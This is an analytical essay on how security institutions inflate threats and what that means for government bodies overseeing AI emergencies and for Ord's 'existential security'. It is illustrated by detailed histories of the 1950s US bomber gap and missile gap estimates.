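# Threat inflation by security institutions, and what it implies for AI emergencies

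## What threat inflation is, and why it matters for AI emergencies

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports. Scholars of American foreign policy use the term mostly for official claims about foreign threats, such as Soviet missiles, Iraqi weapons and terrorist cells. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments run bodies that assess or act on the dangers of advanced AI, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Some people also want governments to use exceptional powers against those dangers. An AI emergency is a situation in which a government uses such powers or is under pressure to use them.

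Exceptional powers usually come with a promise that they will end when the danger has passed, so somebody has to determine when it has. The obvious candidate is the body that has been monitoring the danger, since it has the staff, the technical skill and the secret information. But that body also owes its budget, and perhaps its existence, to the danger. If it declares the danger over, it will be blamed if disaster follows and will no longer be needed if it was right, whereas it risks very little by saying nothing. It might still behave well, as plenty of people do when their interests point the other way. Security agencies have already been in this position, and their record can help show how such a body would behave, but judging that record requires some care about what counts as exaggeration.

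### What counts as inflation

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) collects a dozen essays on threat inflation, many of them about the Iraq war. It defines threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". The standard is what a person with no stake in the matter would conclude from the same evidence. This is the right standard, but it is awkward to apply to secret matters, because the people who hold the evidence nearly always have a stake.

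In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation more broadly, as any speech that gives "an exaggerated sense of danger". It "need not involve lying". Often the speaker names a worst case and leaves out its probability. Friedman imagines someone warning beginner skiers on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches, using stories of heliskiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every story may be true, but the beginners still get a badly wrong idea of their own risk.

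Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, by contrast, reserves the term "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration. When officials sincerely think a threat is massive and appeal to fear to prompt action, Rosenberg calls it "threat emphasis". Rosenberg admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. That seems a good reason to leave intention out of the definition, since outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence behind it but can rarely find out what an official privately believed. The useful question is whether disinterested analysis of the available evidence would have supported the claim.

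Arguments about security agencies tend to run together lying, selective emphasis, honest overestimates and prudent warnings. They deserve different verdicts.

Lying means asserting what one knows to be false. Clear cases of lying about threats are hard to find, because warnings are so often about what *could* happen. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American military commander in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". Clay admitted years later that his superiors had asked him for the cable. According to a Cato Institute study of threat inflation, nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to war. Yet it is difficult to find a sentence in Clay's warning that was strictly false.

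Selective emphasis, as in the skiing case, means choosing true statements so that the listener will draw a false conclusion. Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, described the rhetoric that was sometimes needed to sell the Cold War to Americans as "clearer than truth".

An honest overestimate is an estimate that proves too high although it was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Officials who sincerely believe their estimates can still be inflating a threat if a sense of power has distorted their judgment. *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of how people perceive threats, reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which a sense of power led people to think more intuitively and to see threats as larger and more urgent. Russian elites who felt that their country was on the rise were also more inclined to see NATO and Ukraine as threatening.

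Prudent warning is about how to respond to a danger, given its size. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as the precautions that would prevent it, the precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. An adviser who warns each time the chance reaches 2 percent will, on average, raise 49 false alarms for every real one, but all 50 warnings will have been justified. The warning becomes inflated when the adviser describes the disaster and leaves out the 2 percent chance. Friedman concedes that the line between prudent warning and inflation can be difficult to draw, "especially when the speaker's job is to warn". This difficulty matters for AI security bodies because warning is a large part of what governments want them to do.

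This is why a failed prediction does not, by itself, show inflation. The forecaster may have honestly given the threat low odds, and it didn't happen. The warning may have led people to take precautions that removed the danger. Or the evidence may have been misleading. A correct prediction doesn't rule out inflation either, since even someone who exaggerates wildly will sometimes be right by luck.

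### Who makes the estimate

In the American cases, the records often include a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as how many long-range missiles an enemy will have in five years. The agencies contribute evidence, their representatives argue over a draft, and an agency that cannot accept a judgement may record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. The finished document goes to the president and other senior officials, usually in secret. An NIE is among the best records for later distinguishing inflation from honest error, because it shows what the agencies were prepared to sign on a given date and who disagreed.

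The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) exists largely to assess dangers, whereas an air force exists to counter them, and its intelligence officers count enemy bombers for an organisation that wants to buy bombers of its own. In a Cato Institute chapter, Friedman expects the CIA to be more accurate because accuracy is its mission. But Friedman also gives reasons why the CIA will drift towards the military's view. Military analysts may persuade it, it may compromise to avoid being alone in its view, and it works for presidents who have also been listening to the generals.

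The same distinction applies to AI. A team that tests models and publishes its findings is in the CIA's position, at least formally, while an office whose funding pays for countermeasures is closer to the air force's. Rosenberg observes that a bureaucracy set up for one specific threat has a particular incentive to keep that threat looking serious. An AI security body could easily end up both testing models and paying for countermeasures.

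### Five tests

Five questions help to separate inflation from honest overestimate:

1. What did the evidence support at the time?
2. Did anyone suppress dissent, or did it reach the people who had to decide?
3. Did the errors all run one way?
4. Who benefited from the higher estimate?
5. How fast did the estimate fall once better evidence came in?

Judgments about whether officials inflated a threat should rest mainly on the evidence available at the time, which is easily confused with hindsight. In the early Cold War, for example, officials feared that the Soviet Union would invade Western Europe. The Cato Institute study quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that the Soviet archives have yet to reveal any serious plans for unprovoked aggression there. That is useful to know, but no official in 1948 could have read those archives. *The Dangers of Alarmism*, an essay from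 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), offers a better criticism by arguing that a milder reading was available at the time. It says that the leaders of the day had every reason not to repeat the Second World War, and that Soviet doctrine, which looked to a long process of revolution, gave no grounds for thinking that Moscow would risk a major war. The essay grants that other views were also plausible, but argues that officials seem never to have considered this one. If that is right, they failed to weigh the available evidence properly, even though nobody could then have proved them wrong.

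Dissent is easier to check, at least where a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) has preserved it. Recorded disagreement is a healthy sign, but it is worrying when a dissent in the secret text is left out of the public conclusion. A dissenting agency may also think the threat is understated and object that the agreed figure is too low.

Only a series of cases can show whether errors lean in one direction. If estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, five independent ones would all be too high about one time in 32, so five overestimates would suggest a bias. But estimates from the same agencies share sources and assumptions, so they are hardly independent, and selecting famous false alarms makes the errors look one-sided. A fair count has to include misses, where agencies stayed silent about a real danger, and threat deflation, where they presented a danger as smaller than the evidence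 supported. Even the Cato study, which argues that Americans are far too frightened, accepts that Europe underestimated Hitler at grave cost.

Asking who benefited from an estimate is the weakest of the five tests and probably the most popular. A fire brigade gains from real fires as well as imaginary ones. Knowing who gained can help an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether the estimate was fair.

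How fast an estimate falls is more revealing, because someone who overestimated in good faith has no reason to cling to the old number. Friedman predicts that those with a stake in a threat will keep promoting it after it fades, and may even promote it harder. The end of the Cold War gives this some support. Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, later recalled it as one of the biggest challenges he had ever faced, because "we lost our best enemy". Still, the administration in which he served did cut military spending and bring forces home. The Cato study stresses that American strategy grew more ambitious anyway, and that officials found a range of new dangers to justify it. Both things happened, so it would be wrong to conclude that institutions *never* let go of a threat.

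### Existential security and the long reflection

When most emergencies end, people go back to ordinary law and ordinary budgets. According to one school of thought, much more than that has to wait until the emergency is over. Its best-known statement is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk in which Ord previews the book, divides humanity's task into three phases. The first is to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The second is the "long reflection", in which people work out which future would be best. They start building that future only in the third phase.

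Existential security depends on the risk staying low. The forum post *What is existential security* reproduces Ord's worked example. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord considers far too short. If it started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of surviving every century to come would be (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × …, or about 90.5 percent. Existential security therefore requires a risk that keeps falling or, as the post adds, one so small that it accumulates very little even over a trillion years. It does not require zero risk, which Ord calls impossible.

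The long reflection would then take as long as it needed. Ord guesses that it would take "centuries (or more)" before humanity commits itself to any major irreversible change, according to passages of the book transcribed in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). William MacAskill, a philosopher who has promoted the idea alongside Ord, has talked of ten thousand years on one occasion and a million on another. The aim would be to reach a final answer about the best kind of future or, if reason cannot settle the matter, the best available compromise between the remaining views. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, a society that is on track for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. His provisional list of what such a society would need still includes very low catastrophic risk.

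Threat inflation is a problem for the whole plan of postponing reflection until existential security is reached. In practice, that means waiting for somebody to announce that the risk is low and will stay low. If the body responsible never makes that announcement, reflection is postponed indefinitely without anyone having to argue against it. This can happen even if the body is honest. Inspectors can count missiles, but no test of today's AI models can show whether next century's risk will be 0.9 percent or 1 percent. There will always be a respectable reason to wait a little longer, and an inflated estimate will be very hard to tell from a cautious one.

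Ord's partial answer is that the phases are ordered by priority. He says in the talk that it "wouldn't hurt to begin such reflection now", and in 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he says that the conversation is already starting among philosophers and other writers. Moral philosophy can proceed without an all-clear, but the lack of one would delay the part that philosophers cannot do by themselves, in which humanity as a whole deliberates without an ongoing emergency and then acts on the result.

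Meanwhile other people would be making the decisions. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the objection that reducing existential risk to almost nothing would itself require large, irreversible choices about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection is supposed to inform these same choices. If the objection is sound, a security body that keeps the emergency going both delays the discussion and helps settle its outcome in advance.

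Ord's numbers give a strong reason to accept the delay if waiting is harmless. A few wasted centuries are tiny compared with a future of billions of years, and giving the all-clear too early could destroy that whole future. But waiting may not be harmless, because exceptional powers with no end date are one way a permanent totalitarian regime could begin. Ord includes such a regime, which he calls "a world in chains", among his examples of existential catastrophe.

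## The bomber gap, 1955 to 1958

In the mid-1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers, then the main means of delivering nuclear weapons. The shortfall they feared, which became known as the "bomber gap", did not exist. Most of the once-secret records are now public, so readers can trace the mistaken estimate from the first sighting of an aircraft to the forecast of a fleet.

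The scare centred on a four-engine jet that Western analysts first called the Type 37 and later the Bison. It appeared to be the Soviet counterpart to America's new B-52. Western observers saw a single Bison at the Moscow May Day parade in 1954.

### From ten aircraft to forty

*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history of how American intelligence understood Soviet strategic forces, gives the usual account. At the 1955 Aviation Day display in Moscow, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts then allowed for the usual share of planes under repair and concluded that the Soviets might own as many as 40.

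All that observers saw was groups of Bisons flying past. Analysts assumed that the groups contained different aircraft, which doubled the count, and that about half the fleet had stayed on the ground, which doubled it again. The second assumption might have been fair on an ordinary day, but air forces make a special effort for parades. The CIA's historians think the ten aircraft that flew past were probably every Bison the Soviets had.

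The same history gives the date first as Aviation Day, in July, and on the next page as May Day. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, also puts the repeated fly-past in July, though in its version ten Bisons and other bombers went round six times. A secret *NSC Briefing* (1955), written for the National Security Council on 27 April, reports that observers had seen as many as ten Bisons in the air at once during rehearsals for May Day. So there were probably two events, an accurate sighting of ten aircraft in the spring and a trick in the summer.

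The estimates went up before the trick. In April the Air Force reasoned that if ten Bisons could fly together, at least 17 must exist. From this it inferred that production had begun in August 1954, and it projected that the Soviets would have built 55 by the end of 1955 and, with output rising to 13 a month, 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate had allowed for only 50 in service by mid-1957. The count of ten was correct, but the rest of the projected 247 came from assumptions about serviceability and factory output.

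### The forecasts

The intelligence agencies approved National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-5-54, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Main Lines of Policy Through Mid-1959* (1954), a month after the first Bison appeared. They approved NIE 11-56 in March 1956, when alarm was near its height. The later figures come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House paper by the president's son that compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates.

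| Estimate | Soviet heavy bombers expected in 1959 |
|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (June 1954) | about 100 jets and 300 turboprops |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears |
| NIE 11-4-57 (1957) | 250 to 450 in all, including tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100 to 150 in all, including tankers |

The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber, in service. The 1954 forecast of about 100 jets was therefore nearly right, but the annex to that estimate also listed some 300 turboprops, which made the total at least double what the Soviets would have. No air display can explain that part of the error, because observers first reported the Bear after the estimate, during the same rehearsals in April 1955.

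By March 1956 the agencies believed that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in operational units, although they called the evidence about the Bears' assignment "tenuous". To project growth to 700 aircraft in three and a half years, they needed a forecast of Soviet production, and they admitted that they lacked the intelligence to make one with confidence. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike America's nuclear forces. Missiles would not be ready to carry out most of such an attack before 1959, so the Soviets would put a substantial effort into building aircraft. On this basis the agencies expected Soviet factories to produce 700 Bisons by mid-1959, or roughly 15 a month.

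This step multiplied the number of Bisons by ten. The fly-past and the serviceability rule together had multiplied it by four.

### Why analysts expected the American path

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an opponent will do what one would do in its place. Here the assumption had some basis. The Soviets' first postwar strategic bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29, and their first medium jet bomber entered service a year after its American counterpart. According to the CIA's historians, analysts expected the Soviets to keep progressing in an orderly way, probably building something like the giant American B-36 next, and to be mass-producing an equivalent of the B-52 by the end of the decade. When ten Bisons appeared early, the natural conclusion was that the Soviets were progressing as expected, but faster.

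Some evidence also supported a different reading. The Soviet air force had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the Second World War and concentrated on fighters and smaller bombers during it. Afterwards it seemed to care more about targets in Europe and Asia than in North America. A fleet built to attack the United States would have needed tankers to refuel it in flight, and the agencies wrote in March 1956 that Soviet refuelling still appeared to be experimental. They added that the force they predicted would probably need more airfields and longer runways.

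The treatment of the Bear, a turboprop heavy bomber, shows how strongly American habits shaped the analysis. The April 1955 briefing describes the intelligence agencies as "at a loss" to explain why anyone would build it when the Bison, a jet heavy bomber, was already in production. They thought the Soviets had a more urgent need for a large cargo plane that could double as a tanker. The Soviets evidently disagreed. They apparently never found the Bison satisfactory, and the Bear became the mainstay of their heavy bomber force, with new ones being built in the 1980s.

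By the late 1950s Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on missiles instead of bombers. NIE 11-56 had listed this possibility among the reasons its forecast might need revision, and had warned that the forecast could not be made with confidence. But it gave its figures as single numbers, 400 and 300, with no ranges, so a hurried reader would have remembered the total of 700 bombers and forgotten the warning.

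### What the Air Force asked for and got

Calls for more bombers predated the Bison. In January 1948, a presidential commission on air policy called for 120 more than President Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk. The sightings in spring 1955 strengthened the case. Within weeks, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced that B-52 production would speed up by 35 percent. Time magazine reported that this would give the country 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959. Boeing had built about 30 by then and was producing one a week.

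The leading voice in Congress was Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who had been Truman's Air Force secretary. In June 1955, according to the newspaper report *Comparisons of Air Power*, he argued that the United States led in only one of five classes of air power and the Soviets in at least two. The following February, the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, told senators that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s.

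A Senate subcommittee chaired by Symington opened hearings on 16 April 1956, instructed to find out whether the Air Force had the policies and money to do its job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957). The hearings were partly about Soviet bombers and partly about the Air Force's complaints about its budget. *Twining Due for New Questioning*, a press report from the time, says the administration had cut Twining's recommendations for the 1957 fiscal year by $2.5 billion. It also reports that Senator Henry Jackson wanted to recall the generals and the intelligence officials because their testimony did not agree.

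General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, asked for another $3.8 billion. Senate Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion to a defence budget of $34.9 billion, and Republicans offered $500 million. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, called the Democrats' increase "phony" and described the Bison as vastly inferior to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a news report of June 1956. The Senate nevertheless voted the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, about a quarter of what LeMay had requested. The administration had meanwhile raised its own planned B-52 production to a peak of 20 a month by early 1958.

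The subcommittee's members split by party over its final report. *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957) prints the conclusions of Republican Leverett Saltonstall, with which fellow Republican James Duff agreed.

### How the number came down

CIA analysts had begun to doubt the Air Force's bomber forecast before there were any photographs. They studied technical and economic literature, which was useful evidence because a parade could not easily distort it, and argued that Soviet industry did not have enough forges and tooling to build bombers on the scale the Air Force expected.

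In July 1956, the CIA's new U-2 spy plane made its first five flights over the Soviet Union, at an altitude that Soviet fighters could not reach. One of its main tasks was to count Bison bombers, because the Air Force was claiming that the Soviets had almost 100. The U-2 photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. It also photographed the Moscow factory that made them. Based on these pictures, the White House turned down Air Force requests for still more B-52s.

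The pictures were less conclusive than they seem, though many accounts end with them. NIE 11-56 had put the number of home bases for long-range bombers at about 25. If the Soviets had kept all their Bisons at two of them, photographing nine bases chosen at random would have missed both about 40 percent of the time (16/25 × 15/24). A photograph of an empty runway also could not show what a factory would produce in 1959. For both reasons, analysts had some excuse for lowering the forecast gradually.

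The estimate came down gradually. A year after the flights, the 1957 estimate still allowed for 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. New evidence that the Soviets were developing in-flight refuelling had made a large bomber force look more plausible. Other evidence suggested a smaller force. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) recorded ten Bisons at that year's fly-past, the same number as in the rehearsals two years earlier. In the 1958 estimate, the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided against a rapid build-up, and cut the figure for 1960 to between 100 and 200.

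The Air Force held out for the higher numbers. According to a footnote in John Eisenhower's memorandum, the Army and the Joint Staff thought the 1957 figures were too high, and the Navy favoured the lower limit. The Air Force maintained that the figures covered only bombers, so any tankers would be additional.

Secrecy also slowed the correction. Few CIA analysts had clearance to see the U-2 pictures, and the agency's security office would not allow the information into CIA publications. When the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it could not explain why. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to win money, while others suspected that the White House had ordered the new ones to save it. Either suspicion was reasonable for somebody who did not know about the U-2, and only a handful of legislators did. Saltonstall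 was one of them, but Symington, who was leading the public inquiry into Soviet air power, had no official knowledge of the best source on it.

### Deception, mirror-imaging or interest

Soviet deception deserves the smallest share of the blame. At most it doubled the count of aircraft in the summer of 1955, and by then the Air Force had already projected 247 Bisons and the Pentagon had accelerated the B-52 program.

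Mirror-imaging did more damage, because it was the analysts' reason for expecting a few dozen aircraft to become several hundred. They had also recently underestimated Soviet progress, which probably made them more likely to overestimate it next. They had expected series production of the Bison to start in the second half of 1955, but found in April that it was apparently under way. In 1954 they had already conceded that their method had sometimes "failed to keep up with Soviet progress".

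It is harder to judge how far the services' own interests shaped the estimates. The Air Force plainly gained from higher numbers. But the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also put their names to the March 1956 estimate. They were the people most likely to object if Air Force interest had been driving it. They objected only in 1957, when better evidence was available, and the services then split along budget lines. One would expect such a split if interest determines how people read ambiguous evidence. The Army and Navy happened to be nearer the truth, but they had a motive for low numbers just as the Air Force had one for high numbers.

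NIE 11-56 therefore looks mostly like an honest overestimate. It was open about how little was known, but it gave too little weight to the alternative it had identified. The Air Force's own case is harder to defend. Its figure of almost 100 Bisons was more than twice the 40 in operational units that its intelligence chief had accepted in March. Aircraft built but not yet delivered might explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. When the photographs and the industrial evidence pointed to fewer bombers, the Air Force lowered its estimate more slowly than anyone else.

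The spending proved easier to reverse than one might expect. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reports that Wilson later slowed B-52 production, partly on the ground that an improved model was on its way. But the agencies kept predicting a rapid Soviet build-up. In the same 1958 estimate that lowered their figure for Soviet bombers, they wrote that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962, which also proved far too high.

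## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

As the bomber gap faded, American officials came to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and nobody had a defence against one. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ready to launch by the middle of 1961. They had four by then, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and once-secret papers.

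### From ten missiles to five hundred

On 26 August 1957 the Soviets announced that they had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing paper from that December, brings the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

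The new dates came from a special NIE, number 11-10-57, whose conclusions appear in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The agencies thought the Soviets would begin with up to ten prototype missiles, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. At the earliest, the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1960.

The agencies had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles and then estimated how soon the Soviets could produce and deploy that many, not whether they planned to. In August 1958, they cautioned again, in a footnote to NIE 11-5-58, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles" (in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's documentary series). This estimate moved the first ten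 missiles to 1959, the 100 to 1960 and the 500 to 1961 or 1962. The agencies also admitted that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. But a busy official who saw "500 ICBMs" next to "1961" was likely to read it as a prediction.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, thinks the figure of 500 missiles came from the bomber gap. Air Force analysts had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit their supposed American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan argues, the analysts applied the same number to missiles. He is probably partly right, since the belief about Soviet aims did persist after the bombers failed to appear. But the switch was less neat than he suggests. The estimate of November 1957, where Kaplan finds the first 500 missiles, still allowed for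 a large bomber force, so for a while the agencies expected both.

### Alarm outside the agencies

In November 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, delivered a secret report to President Eisenhower. One of the committee's main worries was that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear striking force, on the ground. The intelligence agencies estimated that about 100 missiles would have been enough to wreck almost all of the command's bases. The proposed remedies included spreading the bombers over more bases, keeping some in the air and putting others in hardened shelters. According to Kaplan, the Air Force adopted the measures that helped it argue for more bombers and resisted the shelters, which would have cost money without adding any aircraft.

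The committee's members could not know how little evidence supported the missile forecasts. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, were in a worse position because the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958, so they normally saw only the Air Force's figures. They sensibly checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this allowed generously for error. They did not know that some agencies had come to expect only 50. The agencies had properly recorded their disagreement, but the people doing the most influential public thinking about nuclear war never saw it.

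Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the hearings on the bomber gap, again took the Air Force's side. His source this time was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, which built America's Atlas ICBM. In the summer of 1958 Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that the CIA's staff were hiding most of the Soviet missile tests from him. Dulles had an Air Force colonel investigate. The colonel confirmed the CIA's count of six ICBM tests, and his committee suspected that Lanphier's informants had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

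Lanphier still had a good argument. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. If the Soviets had run only six tests, they could not be about to deploy 100 missiles, let alone 500. Lanphier concluded that the test count must be wrong, when the error was actually in the deployment forecast.

Eisenhower was sceptical about the missile gap, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the earlier "bomber gap". But he could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the U-2 flights over Soviet territory and a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests. When Symington told Eisenhower at the White House in August 1958 that the agencies were misleading him, Eisenhower replied only that Symington's sources could not know everything.

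Publishing the secret evidence would not have ended the scare, because it was too weak. The U-2 had photographed the Soviet test ranges but very little of the territory where the Soviets might have been deploying missiles, and Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The agencies' forecasts did not support his doubts about the gap either. In late 1957, the United States planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, and as late as 1960 the agencies were still predicting more than twice that number for the Soviets. Eisenhower's instinct was better than the estimates, but he would have struggled to prove it.

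John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, citing it as proof that the Republicans had let the country fall behind. He was wrong about the missiles, but his claim was close to what the government's experts believed. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers was substantially unchanged at the time of the election. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy asked his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened.

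### The forecasts of 1960

The shortage of tests eventually affected the estimates. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts advising Dulles expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and the intelligence agencies adopted this view.

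The agencies first estimated how many missiles the Soviets would have in NIE 11-8-59, approved in February 1960 and printed as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They started with the targets the Soviets might want to destroy. To be highly confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961, the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers. Only a crash programme could supply that many, and there was no sign of one. The agencies therefore settled on 140 to 200, enough for a strong deterrent and for what they called "pre-emptive attack capability". The low end corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two.

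The change of method looked suspicious to outsiders. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies were now asking what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles in to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The question was fair, although the new yardstick was better. Dulles spent a day under hostile questioning and was angry enough afterwards to order a much larger effort to find the Soviet missiles.

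The CIA's missile branch soon reported to Dulles that nobody had identified a single Soviet launch site. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites, which it had kept to itself until an interagency committee demanded it in writing. A working group then reviewed about 95 possible locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, which was already known, and rated four of the others as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts also estimated from American missile bases that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

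The agencies could not agree on what to make of this. In August 1960 they approved NIE 11-8-60 (*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), but attached 36 dissenting footnotes. The estimate describes three "illustrative" Soviet programmes, labelled A, B and C, and lists which agency believed in which. A later CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the figures that each programme implied for mid-1961. The table compares these with the other forecasts and the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

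| Date of estimate | Launchers expected in | Air Force | CIA or agreed figure | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 185 | 140–200 | about 140 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |
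| September 1961 | mid-1963 | about 250 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 91 |

The differences mattered because they changed when American bombers would be at risk. The Soviets would be able to damage most of the Strategic Air Command's bases by about mid-1961 on the Air Force's figures, and by late 1961 on the CIA's. On the Army and Navy's figures, the Soviets would be able to devastate American cities but would pose no great threat to the bombers until about 1963. By then the Navy would have missile submarines at sea that the Soviets could not easily find.

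### How much the budgets explain

The table seems to show that budget interests determined intelligence estimates. The Air Force, which wanted missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, fell in between. Many people at the time drew that conclusion, which is one reason hardly anybody in the CIA or the Air Force took the lowest figures seriously.

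But the pattern was much weaker in earlier estimates. As with the bombers, the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy had at first put their names to the high figure, the 500 missiles of December 1957. The Army's only reservation concerned the range of the first missiles. As late as February 1960 the two services expected about 140 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, at the bottom of the agreed range but inside it. (Kaplan dates their much lower figures to this estimate, but they belong to the one in August.)

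The State Department also fits the theory poorly, because it had no missile budget yet chose the high side in February 1960, August 1960 and June 1961. In February, it argued that Soviet planners would think the advantages of a larger force worth the extra effort. The Navy's low numbers also have another possible explanation. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, because he did not think them clever enough. Someone who thought so little of Soviet abilities would have produced low figures whatever the Navy wanted to buy.

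More important, the agencies' disagreements were small compared with the error they shared. In August 1960 the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles for the following summer was four times the Army and Navy's, which was itself more than twelve times too high. Even if rivalry over money explains all of the difference between their estimates, it doesn't explain most of the error.

The agencies all believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force of ICBMs as soon as they could get one, and that they meant to deploy any missile they kept testing. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, describes judgments about Soviet intentions as more often assumed than stated. In this case the assumption was wrong. The first Soviet ICBM weighed about 500,000 pounds, used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, and needed enormous support facilities. This made it a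 poor weapon, though it was good for launching satellites. In about 1958 the Soviets apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated the number of Soviet ICBMs more accurately. The main difference was in their assumptions. This alone does not rule out self-interest as an explanation, since British officials had no stake in how many missiles the US Air Force bought. But for most of the period the British did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe. The Americans did better on these, and later evidence strongly supported their estimate of medium-range strength. Both countries were slow to revise their views. Different starting assumptions could easily produce this mixed record, whereas analysts' interests could explain it only in some complicated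 way.

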